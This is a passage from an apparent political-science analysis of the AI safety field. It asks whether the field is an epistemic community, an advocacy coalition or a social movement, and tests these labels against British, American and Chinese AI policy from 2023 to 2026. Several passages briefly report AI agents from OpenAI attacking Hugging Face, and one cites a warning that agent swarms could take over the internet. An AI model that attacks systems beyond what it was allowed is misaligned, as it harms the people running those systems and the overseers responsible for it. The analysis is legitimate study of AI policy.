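Yudkowsky was writing about dangerous AI well before Open Philanthropy, the field's largest donor, existed, so the field's founders did not get their beliefs from it. It is harder to tell where newer members got theirs, since many enter through training programmes that the same few donors support. The experts McLean interviewed disagreed about how a catastrophe would happen and whether to campaign for a pause, which suggests that dependence on these donors has not produced uniform views. They might still have agreed more than researchers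 with other sources of income would.

Researchers could separate these explanations by coding what people wrote about AI risk in the years before and after their first grant. If people's views were stable, the donor probably chose them for those views. If their views moved towards the donor's, the money may have had an effect, though new evidence about AI could have moved everyone in the same direction.

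Comparing successful applicants with those who narrowly missed a grant would deal with this problem, because both groups would have seen the same news. Coefficient Giving would not suit such a study well, since it finds most grants through its own research and has no list of rejected applicants for many of them. Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund would suit it better, since it takes open applications and made 89 grants in 2025. Researchers would also have to follow unsuccessful applicants who left the field, or they would miss the effect of money on who stays.

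The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 is another way to test whether funding creates agreement. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the largest donors to AI safety, and many organisations suddenly lost money they were counting on, for reasons unrelated to their opinions. If funding creates agreement, the groups that lost the most should have moved closer to their next funder's views than similar groups that had never depended on FTX.

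## Sorting individual organisations and combining the frameworks

Organisations with the same funder can want very different things from governments, so a classification has to start with what each one does. The table below scores eight actors on criteria from all four frameworks. The first three columns come from Haas's definition of an epistemic community. A common goal and coordination indicate an advocacy coalition, cross-border exchange indicates an advocacy network, and public conflict indicates a social movement.

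| Actor | Recognised expertise | Shared tests of validity | Common policy goal | Coordination | Cross-border exchange | Public conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report panel | High | Medium | Low | Low | High | Low |
| UK AI Security Institute | High | High | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| METR | High | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Anthropic's alignment researchers | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
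| Center for AI Safety | Medium | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| ControlAI | Low | Low | High | High | High | High |
| PauseAI | Low | Low | High | High | High | High |
| Coefficient Giving | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The panel looks more like an epistemic community than anything else in the field does, but it scores low for a policy goal because its report summarises evidence and does not recommend policies. The panel's chair, Yoshua Bengio, does have policy goals. In October 2026 he and Geoffrey Hinton joined 400 scientists in signing a letter that called for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). A contributor to the report could have refused to sign that letter without being inconsistent.

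METR and the UK institute get high scores for tests of validity because testing is their main work. Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* page names both among the outside organisations that have tested its models. METR also investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR's policy goal is harder to score. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), Joe Benton, who left to join METR, calls for companies to report near misses and let independent assessors check their safety plans. He speaks only for himself, but METR's work rests on the same idea that outsiders should check what companies claim.

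Anthropic's alignment researchers have no agreed position on policy, but many AI company employees have taken one. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for the means to slow AI development if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The letter is evidence of some coordination, but the researchers score low on cross-border exchange because it was a request to one government.

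The Center for AI Safety does both research and advocacy, so its expertise is real but harder to separate from its campaigns. It coordinates strongly. Its affiliated action fund co-sponsored SB 1047, and in November 2026 the center organised a public statement against Anthropic. In a press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the center said it had "joined" a coalition, but six days later its newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), credited it with leading the effort.

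Coefficient Giving helps to found organisations, which suggests a high score for coordination, but it does not seem to control their leaders' political actions. For example, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the Coefficient-funded organisation Resolution, signed the statement against Anthropic even though Coefficient's main donor had invested in the company.

### Whether the experts belong to the coalition

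One way to combine the frameworks is to treat the field as nested groups. A small epistemic community at the centre works out how AI could cause a catastrophe. A wider advocacy coalition around it tries to turn its conclusions into policy, while a social movement at the edge pressures politicians.

The table gives little support for this nesting, which would require the actors with the most expertise to share the coalition's policy goal and coordinate with its other members. The panel, the UK institute and METR score high on expertise but no higher than medium on policy goals and coordination. They have good reason to keep their distance from the coalition, because ministers would have less use for a testing institute that seemed to work for a campaign.

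The outer part of the nested view is better supported. ControlAI and PauseAI can belong to both a coalition and a movement, because they have the policy goal and coordination that a coalition requires and the public conflict typical of a movement.

The nested view also works better for people than for organisations. Bengio chairs the panel and supported SB 1047. His September 2026 address, *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, combines an expert's account of recent incidents with a demand for action. Irving was chief scientist at the UK institute before he cofounded Resolution. Benton moved from a company to an evaluator. People like these take their causal beliefs with them from one kind of organisation to another, even when the organisations do not coordinate.

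Testing the nested view properly would therefore require a second table, with one row for each person, listing their jobs, testimony and public appeals. If most of the experts who advise governments had also worked for campaigns or signed their appeals, the nested view would be correct for individuals even though it fails for the organisations that employ them.

### The statement against Anthropic

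The main alternative to the nested view is that AI safety is several groups that outsiders mistake for one. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, describes a range of competing voices and ideologies rather than a clash between two sides.

The strongest recent evidence for this view is *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which appeared on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could escape human control, and they conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24.

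*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists three charges that the Center for AI Safety made against Anthropic: that it warned about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as an advantage, that in February it dropped its promises to pause development even if its competitors did not, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Anthropic said it dropped the promises because the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. Mowshowitz quotes this reason in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and calls it an excuse.

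The leaders of the Center for AI Safety, ControlAI, PauseAI, PauseAI US, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute all signed the statement. Some of them used to side with Anthropic. In 2023 Anthropic's chief executive signed the center's warning about extinction, and in 2024 the center's action fund and Anthropic both supported SB 1047. This alliance lasted about two years, far less than an alliance in a mature subsystem should last, which suggests either that the subsystem is still young or that the center and Anthropic were never in the same coalition.

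The signatories are not a distinct group either. They include Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for building AI as fast as possible; Rumman Chowdhury, a leading figure in AI ethics; and Émile Torres, a prominent critic of the philosophy behind much of the AI safety field. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said that the signatories "disagree on almost everything". Under the advocacy coalition framework, they have therefore made a pact against one opponent rather than formed a coalition.

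The statement divides people who think a safety-minded company makes the race less dangerous from those who think it makes the race worse. This is not a split between experts and activists. Besides Irving, the signatories include Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who do technical research on AI safety, and Mark Nitzberg, the executive director of Stuart Russell's center at Berkeley.

Neither Bengio nor anyone from METR or Coefficient Giving was among the roughly 90 signatories listed on the website at the launch. Their absence is weak evidence of what they believe. METR, for example, needs access to Anthropic's models, so it would have reason to stay out of the argument even if its whole staff agreed with the statement.

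### The dispute over quitting

Bengio had already criticised all the leading companies. In *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (Bengio, 2026), an open letter of October 8, he addressed researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He admitted that, because he wanted to continue his research, he had long avoided the thought that it could do harm. He granted that company staff have access to far more information and resources than the public, but argued that companies' safety work does not slow the race enough, partly because it can conflict with their aim of releasing the next model.

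Bengio rejected the argument that each company must reach self-improving AI before its less responsible rivals. He offered his readers an alternative, LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build AI that people can control. The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. As its founder, he therefore had an interest in recruiting his readers, though this does not make his argument wrong.

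The blogger Scott Alexander took the opposite side at the end of October in *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026). SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the view that safety-minded companies should stop and their employees should quit whatever anyone else does. *Against SURA* distinguishes two plans. Under Plan A, governments agree on a global pause, ideally for decades. Under Plan C, which applies if governments fail to do so, safety-minded companies try to stay ahead of the others, stop just before they reach superintelligence, and use their lead to study how to control it. Alexander supports Plan A but thinks that SURA would ruin Plan C for little or no gain.

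In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) replies that a company could pause on its own, move its staff to safety research, and resume training if no other company followed. Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, goes further in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He thinks Plan C is in practice the same as openly racing to dominate AI, because in both cases people who trust themselves hurry to build a dangerous technology first. He believes AI thinkers in the San Francisco Bay Area have moved from a "large-coalition" outlook to a "small-coalition" one.

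Some of this disagreement is about tactics. Mowshowitz (2026) sharply criticises Alexander in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, but notes that Alexander still supports campaigning for a global pause and that their practical differences are smaller than they seem. In the advocacy coalition framework, people who want governments to stop AI development share a policy core belief, and they can disagree about who should quit a job while remaining in the same coalition.

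A social movement is less able to absorb the same disagreement, because its collective identity depends on who its opponents are. A supporter of Plan C may see Anthropic as the best hope if governments fail, while most of the activists who signed the November statement see it as an opponent. The field can therefore be one coalition but unable to form one movement, at least as long as its members disagree about Anthropic.

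### A movement within science

Two sociologists, Scott Frickel and Neil Gross, proposed another label in 2005. They defined a **scientific/intellectual movement** as a collective effort to pursue a research programme against resistance from other scientists or scholars. Its members mainly want to change their own field. Frickel and Gross thought such a movement was more likely to arise and succeed under four conditions:

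- Some high-status researchers are dissatisfied with the dominant ideas in the field.
- The movement can obtain jobs, prestige and money.
- It has places to recruit and train people, such as laboratories and conferences.
- Its members present their ideas in terms that matter to others in the field.

AI safety research has met all four conditions. Russell, and later Hinton and Bengio, had the status to criticise the direction of AI research. Philanthropists supplied money when universities would not, and LessWrong and MATS brought in newcomers. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* presented the worry about runaway machines as a set of ordinary engineering problems.

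This label explains the growth of the research, and its separate forums and tests of validity, better than any of the four main frameworks. But it fits AI safety in 2016 better than in 2026, because much of the resistance has gone and a movement of this kind ends once its ideas become normal science. The label also explains little about government decisions, which are not settled by agreement among scientists.

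### A coalition held together by a story

Maarten Hajer developed the idea of a **discourse coalition** in a 1995 study of the politics of acid rain in Britain and the Netherlands. Such a coalition consists of a set of story lines, the people who use them, and the practices that fit them. A story line is a short account that lets people talk about a complicated problem without agreeing on the details. The coalition's members need not share deep beliefs, coordinate or even meet.

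The statement against Anthropic has this kind of story line, in which a company convinced of its own goodness is gathering dangerous power. An accelerationist can read it as a warning about one company controlling a technology that everyone should have, while a safety researcher can read it as a warning about a technology that nobody may be able to control. The statement's first sentence mentions both dangers, so neither reader has to accept the other's reasons.

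*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) brings together an even more varied group around the idea that humans should stay in charge of AI. Its supporters include ControlAI, PauseAI, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. Hajer's concept of a discourse coalition describes this alliance better than the advocacy coalition framework does, because a teachers' union can endorse the idea without working with PauseAI afterwards.

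Membership requires so little that the concept can't explain who will do the work of passing a law, but it does offer a way to measure success. Hajer considered a discourse dominant when people had to use its terms to be taken seriously and institutions had built its ideas into their routines. AI safety may have begun to meet the first condition, since in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all supported some limit on the pace of development. Meeting the second would require the companies to change how they decide when to train a new model.

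### AI staff as workers

None of these labels reflects the fact that most AI researchers are employees. Belfield analysed them both as an epistemic community and as workers with bargaining power. He used the economists' distinction between exit (leaving a job) and voice (staying and trying to change the employer's behaviour). Workers have bargaining power when they can inflict losses on an employer that refuses to agree, without suffering heavy losses themselves.

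He listed five things that affect this power: what the organisation sells, how it produces its goods, how bargaining works, the state of the economy, and how committed employees are to acting together. In 2020 he thought all five favoured AI researchers. Companies needed the researchers' scarce skills, and those that sold to the public also had to worry about their reputations. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had said that researchers could "vote with their feet".

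Employees tried both voice and exit in 2026. After the July letter, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 9. He had left OpenAI to join Anthropic, and AFP's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that he was leaving the industry. Others had quit AI companies with similar warnings, but *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) points out that this time important staff who still worked there endorsed the warning in public, so his exit and their voice had a combined effect.

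The companies made concessions within a week. *保安全还是保速度？* (Lü, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace and promised outside evaluators almost the same access as employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised similar access. The timing fits Belfield's theory, but the companies had other reasons to make such promises. AI agents had recently caused serious incidents, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Lü does not connect the promises with Coxon's resignation.

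If the resignation did help make the companies give way, it probably did so through publicity, since Anthropic could replace one researcher. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk in the days that followed. A resignation works this way only if people trust the person who resigns, so its influence depends partly on the expertise that Haas emphasised.

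Bargaining theory also assumes that workers and managers want different things. In 2026 employees asked the US government to make a slowdown possible, and several of their bosses soon called for a slowdown too. Each company feared that its rivals would continue if it slowed down, and a strike at one company would not remove that fear. Benton adds that companies could face legal action under competition law if they agreed to restrain themselves together.

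The employees' bargaining power may not last. The companies are trying to build AI systems that can do the work of AI researchers, and if they succeed they will need fewer of the researchers who object. If the companies go public, researchers with valuable shares may not want to damage their employer, but once they can sell the shares they no longer depend on a salary. Some employees are also too fatalistic to commit to collective action. Coxon said his former colleagues had accepted the race and thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible.

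Belfield's analysis is therefore most useful for decisions a single company can make, such as how much access to give evaluators or whether to take a military contract. A company's staff have less power over the race between companies.

### How advocacy affects experts' credibility

Someone who is both an expert and an activist can give activists authority and bring experts an audience. PauseAI gained such authority when it took Evan Hubinger's risk estimate to Downing Street. But officials and voters may stop treating the experts as experts.

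Experiments on climate scientists' credibility suggest that this danger depends on what the expert recommends. In 2017 John Kotcher and colleagues showed each of 1,235 Americans one of six statements by a fictional climate scientist, ranging from a report of a recent finding to calls for specific policies. Participants found the scientist just as credible when he called for limits on emissions from coal plants as when he reported the finding. He lost credibility only when he recommended building more nuclear plants.

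Taking sides in an election can do more damage. Floyd Jiuyun Zhang (2023) told some participants in an experiment that the scientific journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president. Donald Trump's supporters who were told this trusted *Nature* much less and were less likely to request its articles on COVID-19 vaccines. They also lost some trust in scientists in general. Biden's supporters hardly changed their opinions.

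Shahzeen Attari and colleagues (2016) found that people considered climate researchers less credible, and took their advice less seriously, if the researchers used a lot of energy themselves. AI researchers who warn of extinction while helping to build more powerful models may have the same problem. If so, following Bengio's advice to quit could make their warnings more persuasive, but they would lose access to the models.

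These results suggest that AI experts can warn about catastrophic risks and call for regulation without losing much credibility. Demanding a halt to AI development may hurt their credibility more, since a halt is more like the unpopular policy in Kotcher's experiment, and campaigning for a candidate may hurt it the most. But the experiments measured how ordinary people reacted to a single message about subjects other than AI. A minister who has worked with a scientist for years may react differently. To test this for AI, researchers could show officials the same technical briefing and vary only whether its author had signed a call for a pause.

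Opponents already try to use activism against the experts. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes how, after Coxon resigned, social media accounts accused both former AI company employees and safety organisations of taking part in a paid influence campaign. Johnston argues that people in the industry helped spread the accusation. He is not neutral, since he runs a group that campaigns on AI and signed the statement against Anthropic. Even so, the attacks he describes show that a distinction between experts and activists does not protect the experts if their opponents ignore it.

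Quarrels within the field can have a similar effect. *Bridging the Gap* warns that officials may treat a divided community as a set of interest groups instead of an epistemic community. Its example is nanotechnology, where a 2003 public dispute between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley reduced a complicated subject to a caricature. The disputes of autumn 2026 carry the same risk, though governments may also trust experts more if the experts disagree openly.

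An evaluator's appearance of independence may matter as much as the quality of its tests. Benton joined METR after writing that AI companies were endangering everyone's lives. A company that disliked METR's results could quote him to question its independence, even though the statement does not make him a worse scientist. METR could protect itself by publishing its criteria before each test, so that anyone could check whether the result follows from them.

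### Whether a mixed label predicts anything

A sceptic could object that calling the field part epistemic community, part coalition and part movement explains nothing, because the description would fit whether experts or protesters persuaded a minister. A label loose enough to fit every row of the table would also fit a trade union or a church.

The objection is correct about a single mixed label for the whole field, but not about a classification that labels each organisation separately in advance, because that classification can turn out to be wrong. Haas's withdrawal test is one way to check. If the classification is right, strong evidence that AI systems are unlikely to seek power would lead METR and the UK institute to change their tests and advice, while PauseAI would keep its demand and rely more on other dangers. The classification would be wrong about METR's place in an epistemic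 community if METR defended its old advice as stubbornly as a campaign group, and wrong to call PauseAI a movement if it called off its campaign.

The dispute over Anthropic allows a similar test. If the Center for AI Safety and Anthropic belong to one coalition, they should be able to work for the same bill again despite the November statement. If they repeatedly oppose each other on bills, each time because they disagree about whether the state should restrict developers, they belong to different coalitions. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a leaked bill that could serve as one case in this test. Anthropic's draft was stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and it would have overridden many state laws.

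The scores also must not change once the test begins. A researcher who raised PauseAI's score for expertise after it won an argument with a minister would be fitting the classification to the result. To guard against this, two people could score the organisations separately, from the same documents, before the next major decision. They would probably agree about PauseAI and the UK institute but would be more likely to disagree about Anthropic's researchers, some of whom have asked the government to slow down the work their employer pays them to do.

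## What each framework predicts about government decisions, tested on 2023 to 2026

Sorting organisations into classes helps predict politics only if each class leads to a different expectation about what governments will do. The table below lists an expectation for each framework and a result that would count against it.

| Framework | When influence comes | Main channel | Kind of decision | What ends it | Result that would count against it |
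|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic community | Officials face a new technical problem and know they need help | Advice, then jobs inside government | Testing, standards and definitions | Experts split, or political leaders take charge of the issue | Officials settle a new technical question without consulting the experts |
| Advocacy coalition | An election, accident or other shock favours a coalition that has prepared for it | Allies with legal authority | How far the state restricts developers | A rival coalition gains authority | The core of a policy changes while the same coalition holds power |
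| Transnational advocacy network | The target depends on outsiders or cares what they think | Pressure from other governments, and shame | What governments discuss and promise, well before what they do | The target can afford to ignore outsiders | Outside pressure makes the United States or China restrict its own companies |
| Social movement | Elites are divided and organisers are ready | Votes, protest and publicity | Simple demands that a politician can grant | Elites unite, or supporters leave | A well-organised movement meets divided elites before an election and gains nothing |

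All four frameworks predate the events of 2023 to 2026, so nobody designed them to fit those events. But anyone who applies them to AI now knows what happened, and can word the predictions to favour the framework they prefer. Belfield's 2020 forecasts avoid this problem, though they cover only activism by AI researchers and their allies.

### Bletchley and the first safety institutes

British policy on AI changed quickly in 2023. A government white paper of March 29 proposed leaving AI to existing regulators and mentioned existential risk only in passing. On May 24 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the official statement listed "existential threats" among the subjects discussed. Six days later the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence warning about extinction. In June Sunak announced a summit on AI safety. He also chose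 Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had written against a race to build "God-like AI", to lead a new £100 million taskforce. Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano joined its advisory board in September.

In a speech on October 26, Sunak quoted the extinction warning and announced an AI safety institute, which took over the taskforce's work. He declined to rush into regulation, arguing that governments could not write sensible laws about something they did not yet understand.

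The summit took place at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the nonbinding Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Leading companies also made a nonbinding commitment to let governments test new models before release.

On October 30, two days before the summit, President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which required developers to tell the government when they trained models above a certain size and to share their safety test results. On November 1 Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American safety institute in London. She also argued that a faulty algorithm could be an existential threat to an older person who lost health cover because of it. American policy therefore drew on AI ethics as well as AI safety.

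Haas's theory of epistemic communities predicted this episode best. Officials faced a new technical problem, admitted that they did not understand it, and turned to recognised specialists. Some specialists took posts in government, and the British policy that followed focused on testing rather than restrictions. The March white paper and the October speech allow the before-and-after comparison that Haas recommended.

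Company influence is a serious rival explanation. Sunak met the companies' leaders before he announced the summit, the same leaders signed the extinction warning, and voluntary testing suited firms that did not want new laws. The experts and the executives gave similar advice, so we cannot tell from the advice which group persuaded him. Britain also wanted a leading role in technology policy after leaving the European Union, which helps explain why Sunak wanted a summit but not why he devoted it to catastrophic risks.

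The advocacy coalition framework would not have predicted so much agreement. The three-stage model of nascent subsystems explains it in hindsight, as typical of the discovery stage. Movement theory did not predict the episode. Hardly anyone was protesting about AI at the time, so governments can evidently act on AI risk without mass pressure.

The declaration changed what governments said, which looks like an early success for an advocacy network, but no government had needed pressure from abroad. China is a better case of influence across borders. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a small group of Chinese scientists had worried about AI safety since the late 2010s. Prominent Chinese figures then took part in the Bletchley summit and signed the extinction warning, which made safety a legitimate subject for Chinese policy, though less important than economic growth. After Britain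 and the United States founded their institutes, well-connected people in China created the China AI Safety and Development Association, which could take part in international talks. Foreign contacts strengthened the scientists' position at home without any foreign government pressing Beijing. This fits Haas's account of how ideas spread better than it fits the boomerang model.

### The American reversal of 2025

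President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, as the Republican platform had promised the previous July. It was one of 78 Biden orders and memoranda that he revoked together. Three days later he signed an order telling officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's AI order and to undo whatever stood in the way of American leadership in AI.

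On February 11 Vice President JD Vance addressed a summit in Paris, the third in the series that began at Bletchley. He said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety, and that heavy regulation could kill a growing industry. He also said governments should be suspicious when large companies ask for safety rules. About 60 countries supported the summit's final statement, but the United States and Britain declined to sign it.

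Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on June 3. He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

The advocacy coalition framework best predicted the reversal of Biden's AI policy. The election gave legal authority to people who thought the state should leave developers alone, and they did not claim that new research had shown AI to be safer. The policy was also easy to undo because it rested on an executive order rather than a law.

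Britain also had an election. Its AI Safety Institute survived when Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024, because neither party opposed it. On February 14, 2025, three days after Vance's speech, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The advocacy coalition framework cannot easily explain that date, because no new government had taken power in London. British ministers may have wanted to stay close to Washington, but the timing alone does not prove it.

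Haas expected experts' influence to last longer once they had jobs inside government. The American institute's record partly supports this, since the experts' methods survived better than their account of the danger. The institute kept testing models, and the administration's action plan of July 2025 assigned it more evaluations, including evaluations of Chinese models. But its priorities were now cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons, which the Commerce Department called "demonstrable risks", and did not include loss of human control.

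Network and movement theories are consistent with the reversal but add little to its explanation. Other countries had nothing to threaten Washington with when it refused to sign in Paris, and PauseAI was too small to make the revocation politically damaging. Public opinion still set some limits, since almost every senator voted that summer to reject the proposed ban on state AI laws.

### Kalish on great-power rivalry

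In a thesis dated April 2025, Daniel Kalish offers another reason why researchers, scientists and advocates from several countries failed to win lasting influence over AI policy in the United States and China. Drawing on case studies of both countries from 2015 to 2024, Kalish argues that the AI safety field had acquired many attributes of an epistemic community, but that competition between the great powers constrained it.

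The argument comes from realism, a theory of international relations that says states put their own power and security first because no higher authority protects them. Unlike Haas, realists expect governments to know already that they want to stay ahead of a rival. Realists therefore predict that governments will listen to experts who help them do so and ignore experts who would slow them down.

According to Kalish, American officials were open to safety regulation at first, but political fragmentation and pressure to deregulate ended that openness, and the government went back to treating AI mainly as a strategic asset to deploy. In China, the state endorsed AI ethics principles and gave experts a place in official institutions, but policy still put ideological conformity and national security first. Kalish concludes that governments can sideline even a strong community of experts when its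 agenda conflicts with their ideas about power and technological dominance.

This improves on a simple reading of Haas, who paid more attention to how experts gain influence than to how they lose it through rivalry. It also fits Britain, which has kept its institute and is not competing for first place. American leaders have often used the argument. Trump told reporters in September 2026 that he had not wanted to cooperate much with China on AI because the United States was ahead.

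Rivalry alone cannot explain the timing, however. The United States imposed broad controls on chip exports to China in October 2022 and tightened them about two weeks before Biden signed his order, so rivalry was already intense when the experts had their greatest success. The election better explains why policy changed in January 2025 and not before. Kalish's account can include the election, since it mentions fragmentation and deregulation, but then domestic politics explains much of the change.

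Judging by McLean's interviews, the experts may also have been less united than Kalish suggests. If so, Haas's theory could explain their limited influence without reference to China. A researcher could test the two explanations on questions where the experts agreed. If governments rejected the experts' advice on those questions because it would slow them down, rivalry with China was the obstacle.

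Rivals can also cooperate on the most extreme dangers. CNAS (2025), an American security think tank, described catastrophic risk as the most prominent subject of AI diplomacy between the United States and China in recent years. It thought this emphasis had harmed the United States by letting China offer other countries a more positive vision of AI. Kalish's theory is compatible with a modest agreement like the incident channel of September 2026, which slows neither side, but a joint limit on training new models would be harder to reconcile with it.

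Safety arguments sometimes strengthen the rivalry, too. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* points out that chip export controls, which are mostly about competition, also count as safety policy when they limit the spread of the most capable systems. Fear of what AI could do also makes the prospect of China developing powerful AI first more alarming. Governments that reason this way have accepted the experts' warning about powerful AI but drawn the opposite conclusion about what to do.

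A politician may also cite China to justify a policy he wants for other reasons. One way to check is to see how an administration treats rules that have little to do with international competition, such as limits on chatbots for children. If it resists those just as firmly, rivalry with China is probably not its main motive.

### From "hoax" to task force

Kalish's argument came under more strain in autumn 2026, because public concern rose sharply while the rivalry continued. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 9. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in an essay that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

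Trump replied on September 14 that talk of AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he called the campaign against AI a conspiracy that pleased only China, and thought a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed. He had been less absolute shortly before, when he accepted that "we can put guardrails" but complained that "negative forces" were warning of things that would not happen (Fortune, *While Barack Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue*, 2026).

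Two weeks later Trump invited the companies' leaders to the White House, where they signed an accord with him. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, list the signatories as Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk. Each company promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. The accord was voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and some companies were already taking some of these steps. According to its text, turning the steps into law might eventually make sense. The same day, Trump promised that the government would not limit AI development.

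On October 4 he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred name for AI. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Clayton serves on it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. None of the four is an AI safety researcher. The group is supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and AI companies, but its first stated purpose is to keep America in the lead.

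The announcement did not change Trump's position on binding rules, though he had moved from denying AI's danger to talking about managing it. On November 19, more than two weeks after his party had lost the midterms, he told foreign leaders in Shenzhen that AI had some "bad elements" that needed careful management. He then said that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

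The advocacy coalition framework predicted this combination of secondary concessions and a stable core policy. The attack on Hugging Face was an internal event that gave supporters of regulation an opportunity, but their opponents still controlled the White House, so the core of federal policy survived. A voluntary accord and a consultative body are the sort of concessions a coalition makes to protect its main position.

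Movement theory predicted that politicians would respond, because elites were unusually divided. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’*, describes Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon uniting against AI while Trump favored acceleration. Many Republican candidates also broke with the president (ABC News, *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues*, 2026). But the theory does not predict how much a movement will get. In Gamson's terms, the task force offers critics some acceptance as people worth consulting without giving them what they want. It did not satisfy the public either. Three days after the announcement, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that most voters wanted new regulations and thought the administration and Congress took the risks too lightly (quoted in Political Wire, *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously*,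 2026).

In Haas's framework, the events of the autumn confirm that experts lose control of an issue once leaders take charge of it. The experts' warnings helped to start the surge, and outside audits are the kind of technical measure they can agree on. But President Trump dismissed the causal belief behind their advice and negotiated with executives instead. The theory of advocacy networks explains the least. Trump dealt with China because Xi Jinping was visiting, and nothing suggests that foreign campaigners had persuaded either leader to negotiate.

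### The midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, 2026. At least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts changed hands, according to the Associated Press, cited in Franzen (2026), *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*. The new Congress does not sit until January 2027, so how this change of control will affect AI law is still unknown.

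Estimates of how much AI contributed to the election result depend on how pollsters ask about it. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a *New York Times*/Siena poll in which fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres when asked to give their most important issue in their own words. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. These findings are compatible, because someone who cares most about the cost of living may also blame data centres for a higher electricity bill, and will say so when a pollster brings them up. The *New York Times*/Siena poll is better evidence of whether AI decided the election, while the NBC poll is a better guide to whether a politician can safely ignore it.

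AI's critics won most clearly on data centres. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) counts 41 local ballot measures on them, 40 of which went against the industry. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also finds that anger over data centres shaped some key races. *Trump on wrong side of AI issue* (Cupp) describes how two governors who had welcomed data centres, Democrat Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania and Republican Greg Abbott of Texas, had already given way and restricted them or paused approvals.

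These results fit movement theory very well because elites were divided, the grievance was local and visible, and officials could grant the demand. But the movement was mostly not the AI safety movement. According to Cupp, Democrats argued about the environment and quality of life, while Republicans argued for local control. People worried about noise and electricity may still slow AI development more than anyone campaigning against extinction has so far. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports a warning from Goldman Sachs that temporary bans might affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity.

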